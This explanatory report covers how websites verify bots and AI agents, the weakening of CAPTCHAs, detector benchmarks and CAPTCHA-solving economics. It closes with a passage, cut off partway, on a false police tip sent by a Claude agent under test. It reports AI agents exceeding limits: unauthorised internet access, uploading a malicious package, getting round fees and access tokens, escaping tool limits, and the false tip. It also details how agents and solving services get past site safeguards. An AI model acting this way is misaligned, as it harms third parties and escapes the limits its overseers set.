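# Verifying who answers for automated agents on websites, and the limits of CAPTCHAs

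## Bots, agents and the people who answer for them

Since the late 1990s, websites have tried to keep programs out, mostly with small tests that people pass and software fails. The best known is the CAPTCHA, which asks visitors to read a warped word or pick out traffic lights in a grid of images before they sign up or buy something. AI agents are programs, usually built on a language model, that carry out tasks on websites for someone. They now pass many of these tests, and many of them act for real customers whom the site would like to serve. Site owners who once only had to detect programs therefore also have reason to ask whose program it is and who will answer for what it does.

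Take a restaurant's booking page. A user tells an agent to find a table for two on Friday evening. Seconds later the restaurant's server receives an HTTP request, the short message with which a browser or any other program asks for a page. The request comes from a data centre, it carries the name of an ordinary browser, and it contains nothing about the diner. The restaurant may want to know four things:

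- Is the visit automated?
- Which software is making it?
- For whom does that software act?
- Whom can the restaurant sanction if the visit does harm?

Suppose the agent reserves six tables and the diner turns up for none of them. The restaurant could answer the first question perfectly and still not know who is responsible. Identifying the software leads it to the operator, the company or developer that runs the agent. Identifying whom the software acts for leads it to the principal, the person or organisation the agent booked for, in this case the diner. Operator and principal can be the same, as when a programmer writes a booking script for their own dinner. With a commercial agent they differ, and the site deals directly only with the operator's machines. Cloudflare, whose network relays and filters traffic for many websites, describes this as the core of the problem in *Agents aren’t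 humans (but they kinda are)* (2026). It says that agents act for millions of people, and that servers receive the traffic of intermediaries that hide the user.

Someone is accountable when they can be sanctioned, whether by a block, a lost account, a charge or a lawsuit. Having a name doesn't guarantee this. The operator may be in a country where the restaurant will never sue, and the diner may have given a throwaway email address. But a restaurant that takes a card deposit can charge for a no-show without caring much who the diner is.

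How much a site needs to know about a bot depends on what the site wants to do. Nottingham (2026) wrote *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* for a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that writes many of the internet's technical standards. The paper examines whether each purpose requires linking the bot to a real-world entity.

| What the site wants to do | What it needs to know |
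|---|---|
| Stop a visitor from overloading the server | How the visitor behaves; neither a name nor whether it is a bot |
| Leave bots out of audience statistics | Whether the visit is automated |
| Admit or refuse particular bots by list | Which bot it is and who stands behind it |
| Admit bots that pay or hold a certificate | Proof of the payment or certificate; not necessarily a name |
| Show bots different content, for example no prices | In most cases which bot it is and who stands behind it |
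| Let in a hired uptime monitor or security scanner | Which service it is, with reliable proof |

The list covers the operator but has no row for the diner or the six empty tables. Nottingham does note in an appendix that some bots belong to one end user, while others serve a group, a company, a government or several constituencies at once, and concludes that "bot vs. human" is probably an unhelpful binary. Reliably identifying a bot also doesn't establish how it will behave. In October 2026, Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) introduced checks on whether bots the company had already verified keep respecting a site's stated preferences and its requests to slow down.

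### What bot gates protect

A bot is any program that does tasks on the web, so an agent is a bot too. Cloudflare's *Glossary* lists search crawlers and chatbots as good bots, and those used for inventory hoarding and credential stuffing as bad ones. Sites try to block a fairly stable set of abuses, nearly all of which are profitable only in bulk.

*CAPTCHA*, a 2003 paper by von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, begins its case for tests that keep out bots with the example of an online poll. In November 1999 the technology site Slashdot asked which graduate school in computer science was best, and recorded voters' network addresses to prevent repeat voting. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program that voted for their school thousands of times, whereas a student cheating by hand could have added only a few votes. MIT students responded with their own program the next day. MIT finished with 21,156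 votes and Carnegie Mellon with 21,032, while no other school reached 1,000.

Mass account creation works the same way. Von Ahn and colleagues described bots that signed up for thousands of free email accounts every minute. Whoever controls those accounts can use them for fake comments or for spam, where one message in many thousands leads to a sale. Scrapers copy a site's pages wholesale, while a person could copy only a handful by hand. Ticket hoarders buy far more than the limit per customer and resell the tickets. The effect of speed is easiest to calculate for credential stuffing, in which a program tries usernames and passwords stolen from one site on the login page of another. If one stolen pair in a thousand still works, a person typing one pair a minute breaks into an account about every 17 hours, while a program trying a hundred a second breaks into one every ten seconds.

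A CAPTCHA can therefore work even if bots can get past it, as long as each attempt costs more than it is worth. *Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026) describes the original premise as economic for this reason. The price of solving one has since collapsed. The solving service 2Captcha advertises ordinary image challenges at $0.50 to $1.00 per thousand and one common Google version at $1.00 to $2.99, with human workers stepping in where software fails. At most three tenths of a cent per CAPTCHA might still deter someone who posts spam comments by the million, but it is too little to deter a ticket scalper.

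Some abuse does harm on the first attempt, such as a false report to an authority or a purchase the cardholder never wanted, and no price per attempt will prevent it. Agents also make high volume a weaker sign of abuse. If a hundred thousand diners each send an agent to look for one table, they create a lot of legitimate automated traffic.

### From distorted words to invisible scores

In 1997 the search engine AltaVista required anyone submitting a web address for indexing to type the distorted characters shown in a picture. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and IBM coined the name "CAPTCHA" for such tests in 2000, short for Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart, and formalised the idea in the 2003 paper.

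Von Ahn and colleagues' definition requires that at least a share α of people pass the test with a probability above β. It also requires that any program that passes with a probability above η can be used to solve an AI problem that the field agrees is hard. They modelled this on cryptography, where a cipher's security rests on an assumption, for instance that nobody can factor a very large number. They acknowledged that their own assumption was weaker. They pointed out that no proof could show that programs must fail, since the human brain is a program that passes, and many AI researchers expected that all such problems would eventually be solved. They found this acceptable because either the test would keep bots out or somebody would break it and so advance AI.

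The gap between β and η made the bargain workable. A program that passes one test in ten passes two in a row one time in a hundred, so a site can widen a small gap by repeating the test. To push both the failures of people and the successes of programs below some small ε, it needs on the order of ln(1/ε)/(β − η)² rounds. Because the gap is squared, shrinking it from 0.8 to 0.1 raises this bound 64-fold, and people lose patience well before that. At a gap of zero, repetition doesn't help, and once programs do better than people, every extra round mostly rejects people. Distorted text reached that point years ago, as the measurements in the next section show.

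Designers first tried harder pictures. In 2007 von Ahn started reCAPTCHA, which used people's typing to transcribe words from scanned books. Google bought it in 2009 and later applied it to images from Street View. In image grids, visitors had to recognise objects such as buses, stairs and traffic signals instead of letters. Google then began to drop the puzzle. Rijo dates the "I'm not a robot" tickbox to December 2014, an invisible version to March 2017 and version 3, which has no visible part and returns only a score, to October 2018.

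Version 3 of reCAPTCHA works in the background. A script on the page gathers signals and obtains a short-lived token. The site's server sends the token to Google with a secret key, and Google returns a score between 0.0 and 1.0, where values near 1.0 mean the visitor is probably a person. The site decides how to act on the score, and most sites use 0.5 as the cut-off. Systems like this use cursor movement, typing and scrolling rhythm, browser and device details, the reputation of the network address and, in Google's case, any Google cookies the visitor has. After a million assessments in a month, the free tier returns 0.9 for every visitor, with no visible sign that scoring has stopped.

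A bot detector, which scores a visitor's browser, address and behaviour, is hardly a CAPTCHA in the 2003 sense. Von Ahn and colleagues insisted that the test's code be public and that its security not rest on a secret database, but a behavioural score depends a good deal on attackers not knowing how the signals combine. It also measures how closely a visitor resembles earlier human visitors, rather than whether the visitor can do a task such as reading a word.

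That change has made verification more convenient, but it burdens some people more than others. When Cloudflare launched Turnstile, its own low-friction replacement, in 2022, it reported that the switch had cut its use of challenges by 91% and the average time spent in a challenge from 32 seconds to about one second, according to Rijo. But Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) lists legitimate visitors who no longer fit the expected pattern, including a visually impaired person with a screen reader and companies that route all their employees through a proxy. In Communications of the ACM's *Verification Systems Face an Identity Crisis*, Mauro Migliardi of Padua University made the same complaint about privacy, saying that if you clear your cookies and other traces, "then you look like a machine".

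Newer gates move further away from puzzles. The Next Web's *The web is now mostly bots* describes Cloudflare's Precursor as watching a visitor's whole session, whereas older gates checked a single moment. Apple's Private Access Tokens rely on device attestation, a signed statement from the hardware's maker about the device in use. Anubis, which the developer Xe Iaso released in January 2025, makes the browser do a short, otherwise useless calculation before the page loads. It targets high-volume traffic without checking whether the visitor is a person. Someone who opens one page barely notices the delay, but a scraper that opens a million pages has to do the calculation a million times.

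### What a request reveals by itself

Before any challenge or score, a server has two clues about a visitor. One is the user-agent string, a line of text that the visiting program sends to identify itself, for example as a certain version of Chrome on Windows or as GPTBot, a crawler that OpenAI runs. The string helps when the sender is honest, but anyone can write anything in it, and the restaurant's server can't check it. Sites also use user-agent names in robots.txt, the file in which they tell bots what to leave alone, and Nottingham warns that a site may block a well-behaved bot because of an impostor's conduct.

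The IP address, the number to which the server sends its reply, is harder to fake, because a visitor who gives a false one never receives the page. It usually shows which company provides the connection and roughly where, and so whether the request came from a home line or a data centre. It does not identify a person, because a family, an office or the customers of a mobile network may share one address, and an attacker can rent thousands. Nottingham writes that blocking an address also shuts out its other users, possibly for good, and leaves anyone wrongly blocked with no explanation and little recourse. A small operator that runs an honest bot on rented cloud servers also loses any reputation it has built each time its address changes, while a large company with its own addresses keeps its reputation.

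Agents make an IP address even less informative. If an operator runs its agents in a data centre, thousands of diners' bookings may come from one address, and a restaurant that blocks it because of one bad guest also blocks everyone else who books through it. If the agent runs in the diner's own browser, the booking comes from the diner's own address, which doesn't show that an agent made it.

### How much traffic is automated

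The most widely quoted measurement comes from Cloudflare Radar, the company's public statistics service. Rijo puts the automated share at 57.4% in the week to 5 June 2026 and 57.5% by July. At the end of September, Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) still put it at more than half and identified AI agents as the fastest-growing part.

Cloudflare Radar's *Worldwide Overview* reports bot traffic as a share of HTTP requests for HTML pages. This leaves out video streaming, mobile apps, gaming and email, as VPN Central's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare's Web Page Traffic Data* points out. It also counts each request equally, regardless of size. Someone who watches a two-hour film may account for a few page requests, while a crawler makes thousands in the same time. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* (2026) therefore claimed more than the measure supports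 when it announced that over half of the traffic "on the Internet" was non-human.

The figure also comes from a bot detector. Cloudflare scores requests from 1 to 99, and according to its *Bot classes*, Radar counts scores of 1 to 29 as bot traffic and 30 or above as human. An agent that drives a normal browser well enough to score 30 is therefore counted as human. Fortune (2026) raised this objection to bot counts in general, saying they capture only traffic that declares itself or matches a known signature. The true automated share may well be higher, though Migliardi's privacy-minded users bias the figure in the other direction, and nobody has a good estimate of either effect.

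In a second series, from the security company Thales, bots made up 53% of the web traffic observed in 2025, up from 51% the year before. Thales' *Bad Bot Report* (2026) classifies 40% of all traffic as bad bots and 13% as benign ones. This split deserves more caution than the total, because Thales sells protection against bad bots, while the total is not far from Cloudflare's figure for a later period and a different set of sites.

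Neither number measures how many visits resemble the restaurant booking, though probably a small minority do. Among the AI clients that Thales could detect, 85% of traffic came from crawlers gathering training data and 15% from programs acting on a user's prompt. Among crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare could identify, training accounted for 52% of requests in June 2026, up from 22% in spring 2025. Thales adds that most AI-driven automation goes unverified, and including the agents missing from its count could easily change the proportions.

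### Signatures, credentials and limits

If a site cannot trust what a request looks like, the visitor can attach proof to it. A few ideas from cryptography and security recur in the schemes that do this.

A digital signature lets a restaurant check that a booking request came from someone holding a particular key and was not altered on the way. The operator of the booking agent creates two linked numbers, a private key, which it keeps secret, and a public key, which it publishes. Before the agent sends "table for two, Friday, eight o'clock", its software uses the private key to compute a signature from that text, then sends the signature with the message. The restaurant checks the signature with the public key, and the check fails if anyone has changed Friday to Saturday. The public key cannot produce signatures, so the restaurant can verify the operator's messages but cannot forge them.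 Signatures would let websites recognise a bot even after its IP address changes, which is the aim of Web Bot Auth, a scheme for signed requests. However, a signature proves only that the sender had the private key. A thief who copies the key can also sign messages until the operator cancels it, and the signature reveals nothing about the diner unless the operator chooses to include that information.

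Signatures also make every visit recognisable as coming from the same signer. This may be acceptable for a company, but a person who signed every web request with one key could be tracked across the web. Anonymous credentials are designed to prevent this. For example, a museum might admit residents of its city for free. The city library, as the vouching party, checks a resident's address once and issues a signed credential to the resident's phone. At the museum, the phone proves that it holds a valid credential from the library and discloses nothing else. In an older method, the library signs a slip without seeing the number on it, as if through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. When the resident later hands over the slip, the library cannot tell which day it signed it. Two visits are unlinkable if nobody can tell that they came from the same holder, even when the library and museum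 compare their records. How well this hides someone depends on how many credentials the library has issued, and with only three it hides very little.

Perfect unlinkability would let one resident lend the phone to a hundred tourists undetected. Suppose the museum limits each resident to one free entry per month. To enforce this, the phone computes a code called a nullifier by feeding a secret from the credential, the museum's name and "December 2026" into a one-way function, which always gives the same output for the same inputs and which nobody can practically reverse. A second visit in December produces the same code, so the museum refuses it. The codes for January and for the theatre next door look unrelated, so the two institutions learn nothing by comparing lists. The phone must also prove that it computed the code from a genuine credential, or a visitor could invent a new code each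 time.

The museum's rule is a rate limit, a cap on how much one visitor may do in a given time. On the web, a server typically enforces one by answering surplus requests with the status code 429, "too many requests". Rate limits suit agents, since plenty of automated traffic is welcome in moderation. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) starts from such traffic and proposes to limit it without tying a request to a particular sender. It is hard to define what counts as one visitor. If the restaurant allows three bookings a day per IP address, all the customers of one agent company may have to share three bookings. Anyone can get around a limit per account by opening another account.

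Opening many accounts under false identities to get round a per-person limit is called a Sybil attack. Somebody with 500 email addresses can make 1,500 bookings on a site that allows three per person. The remedy is to count something that people cannot easily multiply, such as a payment card, a phone number or an official document. In 2020, Ari Juels, a computer scientist at Cornell, and his colleagues proposed CanDID, which derives one private digital identity per person from documents such as a driving licence. Juels told Communications of the ACM that this would not show whether the person or an AI was acting, but that it would increase accountability.

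What a site can do about a bot's misbehavior depends on what information it has about the person responsible. If a bot books six tables at a restaurant and nobody comes, the restaurant can charge for them if it has a name and a card number. If it has only a nullifier, an anonymous identifier that stays the same for a set period, it can refuse the same credential until the period ends but can't bill anyone. Credentials are also worth money because they are scarce. Someone who never books tables loses little by renting one out, and neither the signature nor the nullifier will show that another person is using it.

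## How CAPTCHAs and bot detectors perform against AI agents

In October 2026, a company called Proof of Human tested five bot detectors against five automated visitors. Three were AI agents, and two were scripted bots, which follow a fixed list of steps. Each visitor filled in a five-question survey 20 times against each detector.

hCaptcha, a CAPTCHA service that can also score visitors in the background, and Cloudflare's Turnstile both caught 95% to 100% of the scripted visits. Against the agents they did almost nothing. hCaptcha caught 16% of one agent's visits, none of another's and 6% of the third's, while Turnstile never caught an agent at all. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 showed the opposite pattern and did better against the agents than against the scripts.

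Proof of Human sells a competing detector, so it profits when hCaptcha and Turnstile look bad. It also chose the task and the agents, and its samples were small, so its results need independent confirmation.

### What 20 trials can support

With zero detections in 20 visits, Turnstile's true detection rate for an agent could still be as high as about 14% (a one-sided 95% bound). If the true rate is d, the chance of missing all 20 visits is (1 − d)^20, which falls to 5% when d is about 0.14. If the three agents are similar enough to treat as one group, zero detections in 60 visits lowers the upper bound to about 5%.

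The same calculation gives a lower bound for scripts. A detector that catches 20 scripts out of 20 could have a true detection rate as low as 86%, and one that catches 19 could have a rate as low as 78%. Even if chance raised the measured rates for scripts and lowered those for agents, a wide gap remains, so the benchmark gives good support for the finding that detectors catch scripts much more often than agents.

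The results don't show whether hCaptcha or Turnstile is better at detecting agents. In 20 trials, each catch adds five percentage points, so scores of 16% and 6% are impossible. Three catches in 19 trials would give 16%, and one in 17 would give 6%, which suggests that a few trials are missing. If the two detectors were equally good and caught three of that agent's visits in total, hCaptcha would make all three catches about one time in ten.

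These bounds apply only to the survey. Twenty runs of one agent on one page share the same software and similar conditions, and a bank's login page may use stricter settings than a questionnaire.

### Other tests of the same detectors

Mathew Hardy and Mayank Agrawal, who now work at Proof of Human, ran an earlier test as founders of Roundtable. *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* covers five detectors, including Roundtable's own, with 150 bot visits each. Detection rates ranged from 33% to 87%, with Roundtable's product first and Turnstile in the bottom two. Simple scripts made up a third of the visits, so a detector that caught every script and nothing else would have scored 33%, which fits Turnstile's result in October.

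hCaptcha did better in the earlier test, but partly because of the scoring. Roundtable counted a visit as caught whenever hCaptcha displayed a puzzle that the agent then left unsolved. Many agents refused to try, and Roundtable adds that most of them could easily solve the puzzles when they did.

Two more sellers of bot detection report failures on a similar scale. Resemble AI found that six rival tools caught between 3.1% and 14.8% of disguised agents, while its own caught at least 98.8%. Rijo (2026) notes in *Bot tools caught 3.1% to 14.8% of disguised AI agents* that these figures come without a sample size or the rate at which humans were wrongly flagged. *Nearly two-thirds of tested websites fail every bot test* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a report by DataDome, which also sells bot protection. Roundtable acknowledges that it left out human visitors too. In a test without them, a detector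 that flagged every visitor would score 100%.

The best check from outside the industry is *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026), from Florida International University. It tested eight browser agents on purpose-built login pages behind hCaptcha, Turnstile and two versions of reCAPTCHA, again with 20 trials per pairing. It judged success by the final page, ignoring what the agent reported. In the standard set-up, four freely available agents failed reCAPTCHA v3 every time, scoring 0.1 against the usual cut-off of 0.5. That agrees with Proof of Human's finding that reCAPTCHA v3 detects agents. But only one of the four got past the invisible version of Turnstile, so Turnstile can detect some agents too.

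In a different set-up the same four agents passed reCAPTCHA v3 in at least 18 of 20 trials, with scores of 0.7 to 1.0. A detection rate therefore describes an agent together with the browser it runs in. Change the browser and a detector can go from catching every visit to catching none, which is probably why Proof of Human, Roundtable and the Florida group disagree on particular detectors. (Roundtable's example of an agent that slips past reCAPTCHA v3 is OpenAI's ChatGPT agent.)

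One agent in the Florida study, Perplexity's Comet browser, declined every trial and cited concerns about bypassing a login. These refusals are weak evidence that the check works, because a check that stops only agents willing to respect it filters out just the best-behaved traffic.

### A strong model stuck on a simple picture

In September 2026 Anthropic reported on a cybersecurity test in which its model Claude Mythos 5 had reached the internet without authorisation. The model tried to register an account on PyPI, a public index of Python software, and met a CAPTCHA that asked which shape did not match the others. *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, 2026) gives the length of the transcript as 1,022 pages. According to a press account quoted in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026), the model went over the same images repeatedly, doubted each conclusion, and took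 so long that the challenge expired. It also failed at one point to recognise that the CAPTCHA had opened in a new window.

Anthropic restricts access to this model because it is so good at hacking. A few days later, the security writer Schneier discussed the episode alongside unofficial reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had cleared all 48 levels of a browser game made of CAPTCHAs. He concluded that it was hard to know what to believe.

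More systematic evidence makes the episode less odd. Ousat and colleagues cite pre-2025 research in which software read distorted text with success rates above 94%. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs* tested three 2025 models on the image grids of reCAPTCHA v2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 60% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56%, while GPT-5 did much worse because it reasoned for so long that the challenges timed out, as also happened on PyPI.

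In November 2026, *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) described the existing CAPTCHA benchmarks as largely solved. It introduced 125 new puzzles that depend on spatial understanding, such as moving a sofa round the corner of a corridor or choosing the object furthest back. The player clicks and drags, sees the result and corrects the next move. People solved 94.1% of the puzzles and took 33.1 seconds on average. GPT-6 Astra solved 74.1%, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 65.3%, and Claude Fable 5.1, from the same line of models as Mythos, solved 44.5%.

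At a success rate of 44.5%, failing one attempt is common, and so is succeeding on the second or third. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) also reports that Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, so the picture puzzle doesn't seem to have permanently stopped it.

Ding and colleagues studied why models get stuck, using 293 failed attempts by three open-weight models whose full reasoning they could read. In 68% of the failures, a mistaken belief appeared within the first two steps. The reasoning contained doubts about that belief in 89.4% of the attempts, but the model abandoned it in only 7.5%. In 58 attempts the model reached the correct solution, but in 36 of those it returned to its first, wrong answer. Longer reasoning often added invented details that supported the original mistake. *An AI CAPTCHA solver talked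 itself out of the right answer* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a similar result from another experiment. A small script supplied the right answer in 0.006 seconds, but a stronger model overruled it and lost 20 points, while weaker models used the script's answer.

People do outperform AI agents on these spatial puzzles, but the gap may be too small for a site to rely on to keep agents out. By the 2003 formula for repeated tests, a gap of 0.2 between people and programs requires 16 times as many rounds as a gap of 0.8. When Ding and colleagues required success on all three versions of a puzzle, people succeeded 84.8% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 58.4%. On a website, this rule would take each visitor about 100 seconds, turn away roughly one person in seven and still admit the agent more than half the time.

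The gap is also closing. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 83.2% on the one set of puzzles that the researchers reran. They also trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 55,000 worked examples, which raised its score from 1.6% to 33.1%, above open models more than 250 times its size. Its scores also rose by 17.2 and 10.0 percentage points on two older benchmarks of conventional CAPTCHAs that it had not been trained on. Because a CAPTCHA has to generate a fresh puzzle for each visitor, anyone who can run the generator can produce unlimited training examples.

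### hCaptcha's claim that its puzzles keep up

hCaptcha (2026) argued in February that its puzzles remain highly effective. The company retires or changes a puzzle as soon as software starts to solve it more often. It reports that total attack volume regularly falls by 70% to 90% on sites that install its enterprise product. That sounds incompatible with catching 16%, 0% and 6% of agents in a survey, but both can be true.

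Proof of Human counted how many visits the detector caught, while hCaptcha counted how many attacks arrived. An attacker who expects higher costs may move to another site, so volume could fall by 80% even if every remaining attempt gets through. hCaptcha's comparison of traffic before and after installation is also weak, because sites tend to buy protection during an attack, when volume would soon have dropped anyway.

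The two claims may also be about different hCaptcha settings. hCaptcha can run almost invisibly or require a hard puzzle, and the company says nothing replaces an active challenge where abuse is heavy. The Florida study partly supports this. Ousat and colleagues show three hCaptcha puzzles that no agent solved, including one that involves connecting pipes. But two agents with built-in solving systems got past hCaptcha in other trials, and commercial solving services handled even the hard setting. So a difficult puzzle may well stop an agent that relies on its own vision but do little against one that uses a commercial solving service.

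Changing the puzzles may keep them difficult for AI models for some time, because models still lack particular visual skills. Perception errors accounted for 57.1% of failures in the three strongest models that Ding and colleagues tested. How long this weakness will last is unknown, but the training results suggest that each new family of puzzles will work for only a fairly short time.

### Judging how a visitor does the task

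If software can give the right answers, a website might still be able to tell it from a human by how it arrives at them. *Process Matters More than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (Rmus, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with CogCAPTCHA30, a set of 30 short tasks. Each takes less than a minute, and most come from psychology experiments, for example remembering a row of digits or choosing cards from decks with different risks. Three of the paper's four authors work at Proof of Human, so this research too comes mostly from a seller.

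The researchers recruited 100 people online and kept the data of 97. They ran GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 through all 30 tasks 50 times each. The agents scored about as well as people on 13 of the tasks. The researchers then trained a classifier for each task on visitors' behavior. In a card game, for example, people and agents differed in how often they returned to a deck after a win or left it after a loss. In two image CAPTCHAs where people and agents were equally accurate, the order of their clicks distinguished them.

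The measure of success was the AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen person a more human score than a randomly chosen agent. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier gives 1.0. On the 13 matched tasks, the task score alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and the behavioural measures gave 0.88.

An AUC of 0.88 is a strong scientific result but only moderately useful for screening visitors. If the scores of people and agents follow ordinary bell curves, a site could catch about 80% of agents while flagging 20% of people. Combining several tasks could improve accuracy, but each one takes up more of the visitor's time.

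The researchers also tested whether models can learn to behave like people, using three of the tasks that work as plain text. A separate classifier labelled at most 20% of the ordinary agents' runs as human. Centaur, a model trained by other researchers on ten million human decisions, passed as human in 44% of runs. Models trained directly on the classifier's behavioural measures passed in 66% of runs on average, and the largest passed in 90.5%. Their average fell to 39% on measures left out of the training and to 20% on a different task, which is no better than an untrained agent could do.

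So a behavioural gate works while attackers don't know what it measures, or while it changes tasks faster than they can retrain, much as hCaptcha rotates its puzzles. No test of this kind identifies whom an agent works for, including *aCAPTCHA* (2026), a timed test designed to admit agents and keep people out.

### What it costs to get through

The economic argument for CAPTCHAs is that they can make getting through cost more than it is worth. If one attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, getting through once takes 1/p attempts on average, for an average cost of c/p. An attacker gives up only when a pass is worth less than that. The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that failure brings no penalty, such as a lost account or a blocked address.

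As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose each attempt costs one cent. A pass then costs an average of 1.1 cents at a 90% success rate, ten cents at 10%, and a dollar at 1%. A spam comment that earns a tenth of a cent isn't worth posting at any of these rates, and a fake account worth five cents is profitable only at the 90% rate. A concert ticket that brings a $30 profit on resale is worth buying at all three, because even a dollar is a small share of that profit.

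The value of a pass is often uncertain too. In credential stuffing, if one stolen password in a thousand works and each pass costs 0.3 cents, the attacker spends $3 on passes for every account broken into. The attacker will continue if each hijacked account sells for $20, but not if it sells for $1.

Ousat and colleagues bought from seven CAPTCHA-solving services, at prices from $0.10 to $5.00 per thousand solves, and ran 100 trials for each gate that a service covered. They counted a trial as a success only when the gate's maker accepted the result. The last column below applies the formula with an assumed price of $3 per thousand solves.

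| Gate | Services offering it, out of seven | Success rate | Cost per pass at an assumed $3 per thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA v2 | 7 | 100% | 0.3 cents |
| Turnstile | 6 | 100% | 0.3 cents |
| hCaptcha, easy setting | 2 | 100% | 0.3 cents |
| hCaptcha, hard setting | 2 | 58% and 100% | 0.5 and 0.3 cents |
| reCAPTCHA v3 | 7 | 0% to 63%, on average 23% | 0.5 cents at best, 1.3 cents at the average rate |

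The hardest CAPTCHA in the table costs the attacker about a cent more than the easiest. Some services answered within about ten seconds, which suggests they used software. Others took between 40 seconds and two minutes, which is consistent with people doing the work, though a slow automated browser would look the same. An older estimate, by Gao and colleagues in 2022, valued the whole trade at $4.8 million to $128.1 million a year. That range is too wide to show much more than that a market exists.

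reCAPTCHA v3 resists these services best, because it scores the visitor's session and there is no puzzle to hand to someone else. But its price can also fall. Ousat and colleagues found that an attacker could prepare once and reuse the preparation, after which reCAPTCHA v3 added no measurable cost per attempt. If the preparation costs F and serves n passes, it adds only F/n to each. With an invented $50 and 10,000 passes, that is half a cent.

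Getting past a CAPTCHA may be the cheapest part of an AI agent's task. A complete login in the Florida experiments took about 6,400 to 77,400 tokens, the units of text by which companies charge for language models. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, a login would cost 0.6 to 7.7 cents, and most of that range is above what a solving service charges for a CAPTCHA.

An agent that fails all 20 attempts in a test could still have a true success rate of up to 14%, by the same arithmetic as before. At that rate, and at three cents per attempt (again an invented figure), each pass would cost about 21 cents. That cost would deter spammers but not people using bots to buy concert tickets.

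A CAPTCHA or bot detector adds a small cost and some delay to every attempt, which deters abuse that earns a fraction of a cent at a time but has little effect on more profitable abuse. This would also explain the drop in attacks that hCaptcha reports, since a site's many low-value attackers would leave first. The security company Kasada, cited by Ousat and colleagues, followed 22 credential-stuffing groups and found that 85% of the organisations the groups targeted had bot detection. Making attempts more expensive would require something other than the puzzle, such as a limit on how often one visitor may try, which PACT aims to set without identifying anyone.

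### What it costs people

CAPTCHAs also burden people, mostly by taking up their time. Mozilla's *Firefox’s CAPTCHA Detection* reports usage data for reCAPTCHA v2 in Firefox. About 8.5% of pages load it, and users interact with it on 1.13% of those. Of the challenges they complete, 59.5% finish automatically after the click, and the rest involve a puzzle. That is roughly one completed puzzle per 2,600 pages, which is a small burden for each person. Over a billion pages, it adds up to about 390,000 puzzles, or some 3,200 hours of work if each takes half a minute.

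Visitors whom a risk-scoring system flags as unusual will see CAPTCHAs far more often than the average of one in 2,600. Attackers can pay a third of a cent to get past a CAPTCHA, while legitimate visitors have to solve it themselves.

Harder puzzles burden human visitors even more. In *TuringSpace*, the human players were three of the paper's authors, and they still failed 5.9% of the puzzles on the first submission. Ordinary visitors on small phone screens would probably do worse. Someone with poor sight may be unable to read a 3D scene at all, and someone with a tremor may see the answer but fail to drag the piece into place. An audio version helps some of these visitors, but Ousat and colleagues cite research from 2025 in which software solved Google's audio challenges as well. The site then has to decide whether to keep an audio option that some people need but bots can also use.

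Invisible detectors spare most visitors the puzzle, but they also have an accessibility problem. Roundtable lists very regular typing and perfectly precise clicks as signs of a bot, and dictation software and some assistive devices may produce such input. Rmus and colleagues took the human data for their classifiers from 97 people in one online pool, and they warn that "human-like" here means similar to that sample. They did not test people with motor or cognitive disabilities, whom a behavioural detector is most likely to misclassify.

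False blocks are the least documented drawback of bot detectors. DataDome publishes a false positive rate below 0.01%, which it explains as fewer than one person in 10,000 seeing a challenge. On 92 domains that use DataDome, AIMultiple measured a block rate of 16.0%. A detector that rarely intervenes will rarely affect people, so the two rates should be reported together, for the same product at the same settings. None of the benchmarks described here does that. On a site with a million human visits a day, a false positive rate of 0.01% affects 100 visits, and a rate of 1% affects 10,000. A visitor who gets a puzzle by mistake loses half a minute, but one who is blocked because of a hidden score may never learn why.

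Detectors also collect data about every visitor to identify the few that may be bots. Ousat and colleagues looked for four major detection services on the front pages of 350,174 popular sites and found at least one on 35,786, about a tenth. reCAPTCHA v3 was on 24,073, so Google's script was gathering signals from visitors on roughly one front page in 15. The real share of sites is higher, because many load such scripts only on login or checkout pages. hCaptcha says its product can work without personal information. *Detecting Bot Detection* (Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann, 2026) examines how common these scripts are and what they mean for researchers who use crawlers to measure the web, since detectors may turn away these honest visitors too.

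Behavioural tests would also collect more personal data. The digit-memory task in the CogCAPTCHA30 battery comes from a standard adult intelligence test, and the card game comes from research on how people handle risk. A site that kept the results would hold something close to a psychological assessment of each visitor, even for a routine task such as booking a table.

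## An AI agent's false tip to the Philadelphia police

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, an AI agent sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic was running the agent in an automated test, using its model Claude Haiku 4.5. CAPTCHAs and bot detectors work mainly by making bulk abuse unprofitable, but this agent put a false statement into police records with a single submission, and nobody stood to gain from it.

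Anthropic made the incident public on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes several kinds of misbehaviour by Claude models during tests and internal work. The models had submitted forms they should have left alone, run commands on an outside server, got round fees and access tokens, and used URL shorteners to escape the limits of a web-reading tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of all these cases to be minimal.

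### The task and the tip

According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model's task was to come up with example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Anthropic's instructions barred it from buying anything, signing in or registering on a site, giving personal details and making destructive submissions, but they did not rule out submitting forms in general. One of the pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police collect tips about open homicide cases, and it had a tip form.

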